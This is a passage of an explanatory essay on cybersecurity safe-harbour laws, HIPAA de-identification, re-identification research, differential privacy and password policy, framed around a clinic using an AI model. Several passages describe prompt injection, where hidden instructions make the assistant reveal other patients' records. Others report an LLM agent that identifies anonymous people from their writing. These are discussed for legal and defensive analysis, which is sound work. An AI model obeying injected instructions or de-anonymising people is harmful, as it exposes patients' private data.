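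The case concerns agents that attacked another company, whereas the clinic has to worry about outsiders manipulating its assistant. Both raise a similar question of foreseeability, but the clinic would find it harder to dispute that the danger was foreseeable, because the NCSC, OpenAI and ETSI have all warned publicly about prompt injection. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, since a danger can be foreseeable and yet too expensive to remove. That argument would be much stronger if the clinic had already made the cheap change of limiting the assistant to one patient's record at a time.

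## How do legal safe harbours for cybersecurity work?

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Cybersecurity safe harbours usually require a firm to follow a recognised security framework. If attackers break in anyway, the victims can recover less from the firm, or nothing. Several American states have adopted such rules, which give firms more certainty about their liability. Without one, a clinic that believes it has taken reasonable care may wait years after a breach to learn whether a court agrees.

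The protection is often an affirmative defence, meaning a ground that defeats or reduces a claim if the defendant proves it. Suppose a thief takes the clinic's records and a patient sues for negligence. The patient has to prove that the clinic's security was unreasonable. Even if the patient does so, a complete affirmative defence allows the clinic to win by proving that it met the safe harbour's conditions.

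### Ohio's 2018 statute

Ohio's law, codified as the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, took effect in November 2018, and several later statutes copy its wording. It covers businesses of any size that handle personal information, including charities, universities and banks. To use the defence, a business has to prove that:

1. It had a written cybersecurity programme, with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and followed it.
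2. It designed the programme to keep the information secure and confidential, to protect it against anticipated threats, and to prevent unauthorised access that would probably lead to identity theft or fraud.
3. The programme's scale suited the size of the business, its activities, its resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools.
4. The programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the statute's list.

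The list includes NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, three more detailed NIST publications, the federal government's scheme for assessing cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the international ISO 27000 standards. To qualify through the payment card industry's standard, a business must also follow another framework on the list. A regulated business can instead rely on the security law that already governs it, so the clinic would qualify for Ohio's protection by conforming to all of HIPAA's Security Rule, which federal law already requires it to do.

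When the publisher of a framework revises it, businesses have one year to comply with the new version. If a business relies on several frameworks and two or more of them change, the year runs from the latest revision.

Ohio's defence works only against tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a data breach on poor security. It doesn't cover breach-of-contract claims or stop HHS from penalising the clinic under HIPAA. But patients can't sue under HIPAA, so a negligence claim is often their best chance of compensation, and the defence can defeat it.

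The statute also counts an incident as a data breach only if it creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. If the clinic's assistant sends a patient's psychiatric notes to a neighbour, the patient may be humiliated or lose a job without facing any risk of fraud. That leak might not count as a data breach, in which case the clinic couldn't use the defence.

### How other states changed the bargain

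The table compares Ohio's law with five later ones.

| State and year of effect | What the firm needs | What it gains | Time to adopt a revised framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defence to tort claims | One year |
| Utah, 2021 | The same, or a programme that meets the statute's own list of practices | A defence to claims about weak security, in tort or otherwise | One year |
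| Connecticut, 2021 | A programme that conforms to a listed framework | No punitive damages in tort claims | Six months |
| Iowa, 2023 | A programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework, or one that costs at least the expected loss | A defence to tort claims | At most one year |
| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees and a programme scaled to the firm's size | No exemplary damages | One year, or longer if the new standard allows it |
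| Oklahoma, 2026 | Reasonable safeguards and proper notice of the breach | No civil penalties under the state's breach law, and a defence to civil actions under it | Not applicable |

Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) is the most generous of the six laws in one respect, because a firm that had suitable procedures and followed them can also defend itself against claims that it responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people properly. It is stricter than Ohio's law in that a firm loses its protection if it had actual notice of a threat, didn't take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of that threat.

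Suppose the supplier warns the clinic in writing that hidden instructions in a message could make the assistant open other patients' records, and explains how to restrict its access. If the clinic ignores the warning for a year and an attacker uses this method, the clinic would probably lose the defence. A general public warning, such as the NCSC's about prompt injection, might not count as actual notice to a particular clinic. A firm's own risk assessment does not count as actual notice. Excluding these assessments removes a reason to avoid looking for problems, but it could also protect a clinic that found the danger itself and did nothing.

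Connecticut limits only punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) withholds this protection if the security failure resulted from gross negligence or from wilful or wanton conduct. Courts rarely award punitive damages for anything less, so the law may give firms very little protection. The Connecticut Governor's Office's announcement of the law, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Strengthening Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2021), emphasised that victims keep their other rights.

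Texas's SB 2610 provides only a partial defence. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) stops victims from recovering exemplary damages, the Texan term for punitive damages, but not compensation. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) describes this protection as "not immunity from all liability." If a court would otherwise have awarded patients $200,000 in compensation and $300,000 in exemplary damages, a qualifying clinic would still owe the $200,000. Unlike Connecticut, Texas makes no exception for gross negligence, so its shield could matter in the worst cases.

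Texas sets stricter conditions for larger firms. A firm with fewer than 20 employees must meet "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 must meet a basic set of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and one with 100 to 249 must follow a full framework. But another clause requires every programme to conform to a recognised framework, so our clinic, with 12 staff, can't be sure that good passwords and training would be enough. *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, adds that the statute doesn't explain when a business counts as being "in" Texas, and concludes that the law will "do little to change the risk calculus" for businesses.

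Oklahoma's law, in force since January 2026, names no framework. Its standard is close to the ordinary one of reasonable security, but it rewards firms that meet it. insideARM's *Oklahoma Amends its Security Breach Notification Act* explains that reasonable safeguards include risk assessments, layered defences, training and an incident response plan, and that they depend on the firm's size and the data it holds. A firm that notifies people properly but lacks these safeguards faces a civil penalty of $75,000. If it also fails to give proper notice, the maximum is $150,000.

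Tennessee and Nebraska protect private organisations from class actions over cybersecurity incidents without requiring a security programme in return, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a comparison of nine states' laws. The protection doesn't apply if the organisation was at least grossly negligent. It can be valuable because a patient who has lost $300 is unlikely to hire a lawyer alone. Oklahoma's legislature considered a similar measure this year, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma Senate Bill SB1716* (2026).

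These differences make it hard to count the safe harbours. The Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025) counts Texas as the fifth state with one, while security consultant Chris Cronin, in *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor There Be Dragons*, counts it as the sixth, "depending on what you consider 'safe harbor' to be."

### The defence in Texas's AI act

Texas also has a separate AI law, in force since January 2026, with its own defence. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework for AI risk. Following a framework doesn't protect a defendant that did not find the violation itself. If the defendant found it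 in other ways, such as adversarial testing, it can use the defence without following a framework.

This defence would hardly help the clinic after a data breach. It applies only when the state's attorney general sues under the AI act, and the act's prohibitions mostly concern deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. None of them mentions data breaches. If a hidden instruction made the assistant reveal a neighbour's test results, the neighbour would sue under ordinary law, where the defence doesn't apply.

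Biometric data may be an exception. Anyone who violates Texas's older law on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, also violates the AI act. The older law requires companies to protect these identifiers with reasonable care, so a company that stored voiceprints carelessly might face a claim under the AI act and be able to use that act's defence. Even then, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the repair.

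### How much a firm should spend

Safe harbours are meant to make firms invest more in security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland gave the best-known answer to how much a firm should invest. If a firm spends nothing on security, its expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss a breach would cause. Spending lowers that chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

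In one simple version, every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion. After the firm spends z, the chance is v × e⁻ᵃᶻ, where a measures how well the spending works. The best amount to spend is then

z = ln(avL) ÷ a.

This is a share of the expected loss equal to ln(x) ÷ x, where x = avL. That share is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for another plausible relationship between spending and risk.

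A firm with a 30 per cent chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $300,000, so it should spend at most about $110,000 on security. Often it should spend less, and it should spend nothing if the available measures hardly work (avL below 1). Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that under other assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best amount could be 50 per cent or more of the expected loss.

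Iowa's statute has a different formula. Under the Iowa Code's *Tort Liability — Cybersecurity Programs*, a programme is large enough if it costs at least the firm's "maximum probable loss", which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. In the same example that comes to $300,000, nearly three times Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. A firm that spent this much would break even only if the programme removed the risk completely, and would otherwise lose money. The formula also measures cost instead of protection, so overpaying for a poor product would count. Iowa firms can avoid these problems by conforming to a listed framework.

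### The losses that fall on patients

In Gordon and Loeb's model, L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a breach would cost the clinic $1 million and its patients another $2 million. If the patients can't recover anything, the clinic has no financial reason to count their losses. Liability makes the clinic pay for some of those losses, which raises L and makes more security worthwhile. A safe harbour that defeats the patients' claims lowers L again, but only for clinics that meet its conditions.

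The table applies the formula above to the clinic. It assumes that security spending is just effective enough for the clinic to reach the 37 per cent ceiling when it counts only its own losses. The last column shows the patients' expected uncompensated losses.

| Rule | Clinic's spending | Chance of a breach | Unpaid patient losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to patients | $110,000 | 11.0% | $221,000 |
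| Clinic pays half of patients' losses | $187,000 | 5.5% | $55,000 |
| Clinic pays all of patients' losses | $232,000 | 3.7% | $0 |
| Clinic would pay half, but a $150,000 programme gives a full defence | $150,000 | 7.7% | $154,000 |
| Clinic would pay half, but a $232,000 programme gives a full defence | $232,000 | 3.7% | $74,000 |

Half may be a generous estimate of what patients recover, since many never learn of a breach or can't prove that it harmed them. If patients do recover half, the cheap safe harbour makes them less safe. The clinic cuts its spending from $187,000 to $150,000, because meeting the conditions frees it from patients' claims and any further spending would mostly benefit them. The demanding safe harbour makes breaches rarer, but patients still bear more unpaid losses than under the liability rule, because those whose records leak get nothing.

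The demanding version also works only if the clinic would otherwise face enough liability. If it expected to pay only a quarter of patients' losses, it would turn the offer down, because its spending and expected losses would total about $265,000 without the safe harbour and $268,000 with it. States where victims seldom win can therefore offer firms little in exchange for better security. Laws like Connecticut's and Texas's, which don't reduce the compensation firms owe, preserve most of the incentive that liability creates but add little further incentive.

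The calculation assumes that the clinic spends its money well and can be certain that a court will accept its defence. In practice, firms may do the paperwork without improving their security, and courts may disagree about whether they qualify.

### The case for safe harbours

A safe harbour gives firms a standard to aim for before anything goes wrong. If a company as large as Wyndham found the law too vague, a small clinic without lawyers will find it even harder to work out what the law requires. A named framework gives the clinic's contractor a list to work through and the clinic's owner a reason to pay for the work.

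Judging security only after a breach can also be unfair. By then the flaw the attackers used is known, and fixing it looks easy. Before the breach, the clinic had to decide which of hundreds of possible flaws to fix without knowing which one attackers would use. If no organisation can rule out every attack, holding a careful clinic liable for leaving one flaw unfixed may do little to improve its behaviour.

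Crowell & Moring suggest that a qualifying programme may also help a firm settle early or argue for lower penalties, even in cases the statute doesn't cover, and that courts and regulators may use the listed frameworks to judge what counts as adequate security. Federal health law already has a milder rule of this kind. Since 2021, HHS has had to consider whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices for the previous 12 months when setting HIPAA penalties.

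But safe harbours provide less certainty than they seem to. NIST's framework describes outcomes and lets each organisation set its own targets, so it has no pass mark. Lawyers can argue about whether a programme "reasonably conforms" to it, much as they could about whether security was reasonable. Nobody certifies the programme in advance under Ohio's statute, so the clinic still has to prove in court that its programme conformed. Cronin argues that firms are safer relying on reasonableness itself, which is already the standard in most states. A clinic with patients in several states would need to meet that standard anyway, because its home state's safe harbour may not protect it elsewhere.

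### The case against, and two vetoes

The main fear is paper compliance, where a firm writes an impressive programme and changes little else. The statutes try to prevent this. Ohio's requires businesses to follow their programmes as well as write them, and Crowell & Moring warn that a firm will lose its protection if there are gaps in implementation. But nobody checks until after a breach, when the patient's lawyers have to use records that the clinic wrote and keeps to find those gaps.

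Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a safe harbour in June 2024 for a similar reason. The bill would have protected companies and local governments that "substantially" complied with security standards. DeSantis objected that this "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data" and might leave victims without adequate recourse, according to WQCS's *Governor Vetoes 4 Bills* (2024). The bill's sponsor, Mike Giallombardo, replied that full compliance "is nearly impossible" because the standards change so often, according to Florida Trend's *Liability Protection*. Both points are reasonable, because firms won't change their behaviour for a safe harbour they can't qualify for, and victims lose their claims and get little in return if qualifying takes little effort.

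Florida's bill also went further than Ohio's law. The Florida Senate's *Cybersecurity Incident Liability* (2024) summarises a provision under which certain failures to comply would not have counted as evidence of negligence, even though firms could have used compliance as a defence.

West Virginia's governor, Jim Justice, had vetoed another bill that March. Troutman Pepper's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors* (2024) describes it as an affirmative defence that, like Iowa's, would have required firms to assess their maximum probable loss. The West Virginia Governor's Office (2024) called the bill well-intentioned but objected that it would protect companies such as TikTok from lawsuits for sharing people's data against their wishes. That is a problem with the bill's drafting more than with the idea of a safe harbour. Ohio's defence covers only claims that weak security caused a breach, so it shouldn't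 protect a company that shares data deliberately.

The objection about compensation is harder to answer with better drafting. A patient can't inspect the clinic's security and may have no other clinic nearby. The clinic can buy insurance and spread the cost of a breach over many patients and years. If the clinic followed its framework and attackers got in anyway, neither side may be to blame, but a full defence leaves the patient to bear the whole loss. Connecticut and Texas avoid this by limiting only punitive damages.

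DeSantis's objection and the law firms' praise are both predictions about how firms will behave. They are hard to test because the Ohio, Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas statutes don't require firms to register their programmes or report using the protection. Court judgments would show only part of the effect, since many data breach cases settle, and a defence that lowers a settlement may never appear in a ruling. Texas may offer a better test because only firms with fewer than 250 employees can qualify. Researchers could compare firms just below that limit with firms just above it and see whether their security spending or breach rates have diverged since September 2025.

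## What happens when a safe harbour names fixed measures?

Ohio's law refers to security frameworks that their publishers revise, but a much older federal safe harbour contains its own list of measures. Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, a companion to the Security Rule, the clinic can share patients' data freely once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier. HHS published the list in December 2000 and has hardly changed it since, while methods of identifying people have improved greatly.

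Suppose the supplier of the clinic's AI assistant asks for all 5,000 patient records to improve its product. Sharing identifiable records for this purpose generally requires each patient's permission, but sharing de-identified ones doesn't.

### The 18 identifiers

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) calls this the Safe Harbor method. It has two conditions:

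1. The clinic removes the listed identifiers of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members.
2. The clinic has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

The full list is in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* and includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The clinic must cut dates down to the year and put everyone over 89 into a single group. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

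Data that meet both conditions fall outside the Privacy Rule, so the supplier could publish or sell them. HHS concedes that some risk of identification remains, but describes it as very small.

HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A clinic has such knowledge if it leaves "former president of the State University" in a patient's record, but not if it has only read studies about identifying patients. New research therefore doesn't narrow the safe harbour, even if the attacks it describes work well.

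### The voter-list attack

In the 1990s a Massachusetts state agency released insurance claims for about 135,000 patients with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Both files contained date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code, and she matched these to find the medical record of the state's governor. Jiang, Liu and colleagues write in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) that her work directly influenced the design of Safe Harbor.

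A rough calculation shows why the list coarsens dates. In a file of 20,000 people whose births are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex (80 × 365 × 2), so about 70 per cent of people have a combination that nobody else shares. If the file gives only the year of birth and sex, there are 160 combinations, each shared by about 125 people.

Estimates for the real population show a similar drop, which suggests that the list works very well against the attack that inspired it. Benitez and Malin, in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, cite earlier findings that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out between 63 and 87 per cent of Americans. Sweeney estimated that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out only 0.04 per cent.

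### Identifying people by other details

Later attacks used details that nobody had thought to list. Netflix had released film ratings from 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, compared these with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. From a sample of about 50 reviewers, they identified two subscribers with high confidence. They also calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates would be enough to single out 99 per cent of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Netflix's file included exact dates, so it would not have complied with the HIPAA list, but removing the dates would still have left each person's unusual combination of films.

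In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model of how distinctive people are and tested it on 210 populations. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. The estimate applies to richly detailed demographic data and does not come from an attack on records that meet the HIPAA list.

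Language models can now identify people from ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were much easier to find than most anonymous users, because they hadn't been hiding their identities.

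Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partially redacted interviews with scientists, released by Anthropic. They checked the matches by hand and, as far as they could tell, the agent correctly named nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. None of this text came from medical records. But the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is that identifying people is now cheaper. People who were anonymous only because nobody would spend hours looking for them have lost that protection, much as small organisations have lost theirs against cheap automated break-ins.

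### Tests on data that met the list

In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) examined 14 published attacks and argued that attacks on badly protected data can't show whether Safe Harbor works. The attackers identified 26 per cent of the records on average, but only two of the attacks were on data protected to a recognised standard, and only one of those was on health data.

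*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes a test commissioned by HHS in which testers compared 15,000 hospital admissions with 30,000 marketing records. They found 20 suspected matches, of which two were correct.

Sweeney later ran two tests with colleagues. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues) used data from a study of household pollution in California. HIPAA had never covered this study, but the researchers reduced its data to the detail that Safe Harbor allows. One team tried to name the participants, and another, which held the answers, scored the attempts. The first team matched details such as the number of rooms and the year of construction to property records it had bought for $35. *Risks to Patient Privacy* (Yoo, Thaler and colleagues) matched state hospital data to newspaper stories about named people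 who had been taken to hospital.

| Test | Data at Safe Harbor level | Matches | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS test, reported by El Emam and colleagues | 15,000 hospital admissions | 2 | 0.013% of records |
| Sweeney and colleagues | 32 residents of one housing development | 8 | 25% of residents |
| Yoo and colleagues, Maine | 105,808 hospital stays | 8 | 3% of 244 people in the news |
| Yoo and colleagues, Vermont | 268,984 emergency visits | 5 | 11% of 47 people in the news |

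The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Eight matches are 3 per cent of the Maine patients whom newspapers had named, but less than 0.01 per cent of all the records. The smaller figure is the share of patients a stranger could name by searching the whole file. The larger one is closer to the risk from a neighbour or employer who already knows roughly when and why a patient was in hospital. The housing development was also an unusually easy target because it was small and the attackers knew which records came from it. When they had only 10- or 20-year ranges for birth dates, they named one resident instead of eight.

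Critics say the risk for compliant data is small. Barth-Jones (2020), an epidemiologist, puts it at 4 in 10,000, the same as Sweeney's 0.04 per cent. Benitez and Malin estimated that 0.01 to 0.25 per cent of a state's population would be unique under Safe Harbor. The two sides mostly agree on the numbers, but these estimates cover only demographic details, and Sweeney's later tests succeeded by using other details. El Emam and colleagues concluded only that the evidence was too thin to judge de-identification. In *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that they all worked as consultants in this field and that El Emam had founded a company in it.

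### Clinical notes

Safe Harbor is hardest to apply to free text, such as the notes and messages the clinic's supplier wants, because software has to find the identifiers first. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39 per cent of the names in a set of nursing notes, where simpler dictionary tools found 97 per cent. If the clinic's records contained 50,000 names, even a 97 per cent success rate would leave 1,500 in place.

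Jiang and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from patients' notes after a standard tool had scrubbed them of identifying details. They had 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital system, and tried the attack on about 17,000 of the patients. From each scrubbed note, a small language model predicted the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. The simulated attacker then searched a full list of patients for those who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best this found the right person 0.34 per cent of the time, 37 times as often as an attacker who always guessed the most common answers.

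The comparison probably overstates what the language model added. Safe Harbor allows a hospital to publish a patient's sex, type of insurance and year of treatment, and the first three digits of a New York ZIP code largely follow borough lines. An attacker with an ordinary compliant table could read these facts from it. A success rate of 0.34 per cent also means nearly 300 wrong names for each right one, and this attacker couldn't tell which names were right.

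In other respects the study probably understates the danger. Its model had 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it didn't search the web or use unusual details in the notes to choose among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues' agent did both. Nobody seems to have published a test of such an agent on notes that meet the HIPAA list, so the present risk to the clinic's patients is unknown.

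### Expert determination

HIPAA also allows a second method, in which a suitable expert certifies that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and must document the reasons. The expert can consider the actual attackers and data, including details missing from the list, such as house sizes or press coverage.

The mathematician John D. Cook points out that Safe Harbor's rule on dates makes it impossible to study seasonal trends in medical procedures. An expert might make the data more useful by letting the clinic keep the month of each visit if it grouped patients' ages more coarsely.

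In exchange, the clinic has less certainty. HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk and requires no particular qualification of the expert, so two experts could disagree about the same file. Safe Harbor is simpler to defend. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that using a method set by law reduces legal liability.

Some experts put expiry dates on their certificates because they expect computers and public data to change. When a certificate expires, the clinic needs a new assessment before it shares more data. The supplier keeps the data it already has, and HHS says the expiry doesn't imply that those data are no longer adequately protected. The clinic could add a contract that forbids the supplier to identify anyone, though HIPAA doesn't require one under either method. Yoo and colleagues object that such contracts discourage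 researchers from reporting weaknesses and may not stop companies with a financial reason to link the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. It applies to the procedure that produces the result, which must include some randomness. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in only one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

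Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is small, eᵋ is close to 1, so every result is almost equally likely whichever of the two records the person has.

Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV, and the true number is 40. Changing one patient's record can change the count by at most 1, so the clinic can satisfy the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. If an attacker knows the status of every patient but one, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the last one has HIV, then after seeing the published number the attacker's confidence about that patient's status can be at most eᵋ ÷ (1 + eᵋ).

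| ε | Average error in the count | Attacker's certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 patients | at most 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 patients | at most 62% |
| 1 | 1 patient | at most 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 patients | at most 99% |

This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, buys later or computes with a better model, which no list of identifiers can guarantee. But each further answer weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the clinic answered ten such questions at ε = 0.5 each, the total would be 5, and an attacker could become almost certain. This is easiest to see when all ten questions are the same, because averaging the answers removes much of the noise.

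The guarantee also doesn't protect the original records from theft or hide facts about groups. If the statistics show that most workers at a local factory have damaged lungs, an insurer can draw conclusions about any worker there, including one who never visited the clinic.

The loss of accuracy affects small groups most. An average error of two patients hardly matters in a count of 2,000 but ruins a count of three. Organisations that need accurate figures also tend to choose large values of ε. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts. At that level the formula alone guarantees very little privacy, although real attackers may learn much less than the formula allows.

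Counts wouldn't help the supplier, which wants whole notes. Jiang and colleagues consider artificial records generated with differential privacy a promising alternative, but the added noise tends to hide rare combinations of symptoms, which might be just what the assistant needs to learn.

### The exemption for encrypted data

After a breach, HIPAA normally requires a clinic to notify each affected patient within 60 days, unless the stolen data were unreadable to the thief. Congress left it to HHS to specify which methods of making data unreadable qualify, and HHS's 2009 guidance refers to encryption standards published by NIST. NIST can revise its standards as attacks improve without a new act of Congress, although HHS may have to update its references when NIST replaces a standard.

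If a thief steals a clinic laptop with all 5,000 records properly encrypted and doesn't get the key, the clinic need not notify anyone. Encryption barely makes the records less useful to the clinic, because staff with the key see them in full. But the AI assistant also works with readable text, so encryption doesn't help when the assistant sends a patient a neighbour's results.

Under the exemption, the clinic can tell fairly clearly on the day of the theft whether it must notify patients. But if someone later breaks the cipher, a revised standard won't protect the data on the stolen laptop, and the patients may never have heard about the theft.

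### What is peculiar to privacy

Safe Harbor shows that a fixed list can keep working against the attack it was written for while attackers find ways around it. Matching voter lists to compliant data still identifies very few people, but attackers moved on to house sizes, news stories and writing, none of which the list covers. HHS could have adapted the rule by reading its catch-all item or "actual knowledge" condition more broadly as the research accumulated. It chose instead to keep the test simple enough for a clinic without a statistician to apply, which is partly why the list is out of date.

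Outdated lists do more lasting harm in privacy than in most of security. If a law required the clinic to use a weak login system, the legislature could demand a better one, and the clinic would be safer from the day it switched. But a new law can't bring back records that the supplier has already sold. Whether those records stay anonymous also depends on what other people publish later. A compliant file from 2010 may have been anonymous until a genealogy site, a data broker or a patient's own posts supplied the information needed to identify someone in it.

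The details that identify patients are often the ones that make their records worth sharing. Removing a rare diagnosis from a note protects the patient but also deletes what a researcher wanted to know, whereas a parameterised query makes a database safer without making it less useful. Jiang and colleagues quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argued that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous "but never both". Differential privacy reduces this trade-off for statistics about large groups, because one person's record hardly affects them. It offers much less for a file of individual patients' stories, which is what the supplier asked the clinic to hand over.

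## How should rules be written if attackers keep adapting?

A security rule can go out of date in two ways. Attackers may learn to get around it, as they did with HIPAA's list of identifiers, or researchers may discover that the measure it requires never did much good. The second happened to the well-known rule that people must change their passwords regularly.

### How NIST reversed its advice on passwords

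NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in 2004, gave a mathematical reason for changing passwords. An attacker who keeps guessing will eventually succeed, so NIST limited the chance of a correct guess over a password's lifetime. At the second of its four security levels, the limit was 1 in 16,384.

In one example, NIST calculated that a system could allow about 65,000 wrong guesses and still meet this limit. If the system locked an account for a day after six failures, an attacker would get only 4,380 guesses in two years (2 × 365 × 6). NIST assumed that users would change their passwords every two years in this example and every ten years in another. At six guesses a day, the password in the first example could have stayed in use for almost 30 years before an attacker used up the allowed guesses (65,536 ÷ 2,190).

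Many organisations required people to change their passwords every 90 days, which seems to have been a much stricter rule than NIST's arithmetic supported. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, traces the rule to an appendix that Bill Burr wrote for NIST, and quotes Burr as saying "Much of what I did I now regret." But the appendix on password strength in the 2006 edition contains no 90-day rule, and the edition's list of corrections doesn't mention removing one.

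NIST also acknowledged that it had little data on the passwords people choose. Researchers at the University of North Carolina later obtained passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts whose owners had to choose a new one every three months. According to an FTC blog post (2016), knowing one password let the researchers guess the next in fewer than five tries for 17 per cent of the accounts, because people tended to add a digit or swap a letter for a symbol. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords, they could work out the current one for 41 per cent of accounts within three seconds each. They had already cracked an earlier password on all of these accounts, so the owners probably chose weaker passwords than most people. Even so, the rule often failed against an attacker who already had a password, which is when a change should help most. The FTC also cites evidence that people choose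 weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them.

In 2009, NIST wrote in its *Guide to Enterprise Password Management (Draft)* that regular password changes only "slightly" reduce the risk from password cracking. In 2017 it said that systems "should not" require them. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals still believed the agency recommended regular changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) strengthened "should not" to "shall not", except when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

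Herley argued that security measures only accumulate, but researchers got the rule requiring regular password changes withdrawn by measuring how little protection it gave. NIST's wording changed to "should not" seven years after the North Carolina study, and to "shall not" eight years after that. A legislature that had written the 90-day rule into a statute would now be requiring something NIST forbids. The payment card industry's standard still requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only protection, unless the firm continuously assesses the risk of each account.

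### Naming measures or naming results

A law that required staff accounts to withstand password guessing would not have needed amending when the evidence about passwords changed. The best objection to such rules is that firms can't tell in advance whether they comply. A small clinic would probably follow a checklist from its insurer or consultant, so it would still be following a fixed list, but one that no legislature had debated.

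Rules that require a result work better when somebody can check the result before harm occurs. A law could reasonably forbid SQL injection flaws in new software, because parameterised queries prevent them and a reviewer can look for code that doesn't use them. If David C is right, no supplier could honestly promise that its assistant will never obey a hidden instruction. But a supplier could promise that one patient's message will never cause the assistant to open another patient's record.

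### Current versions, grace periods and expiry dates

A rule can refer to the current version of a security framework, as Ohio's does, which leaves revisions to people who follow the subject. Federal agencies have less freedom to do this because the rules for publishing federal regulations limit each reference to one approved edition.

A rule that protects anyone who follows the current standard also gives power to the people who write the standard. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. The following year, researchers warned that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output and so break encryption that relied on it. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. Under such a rule, a firm could have used the generator for eight years without losing its legal protection.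 Companies can influence standards too, because they can afford to send staff to the meetings. A legislature could reduce this risk by listing several frameworks, though firms might then pick the easiest.

Grace periods exist because small firms can't rewrite their security programmes every few months. Florida's bill instead required firms to keep up with a framework's revisions, as Troutman Pepper explain, but only "substantially", and was vetoed for that leniency.

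The BeyondTrust flaw, which attackers were using within four days, is only partly a fair argument against a year's grace period. If a framework already requires prompt patching, the grace period doesn't excuse a firm from installing a patch. It matters when a new attack calls for a measure that the framework doesn't yet contain. A year may then be reasonable for replacing a records system, but it is far too long for changing a setting, so the period could depend on how much work the change needs.

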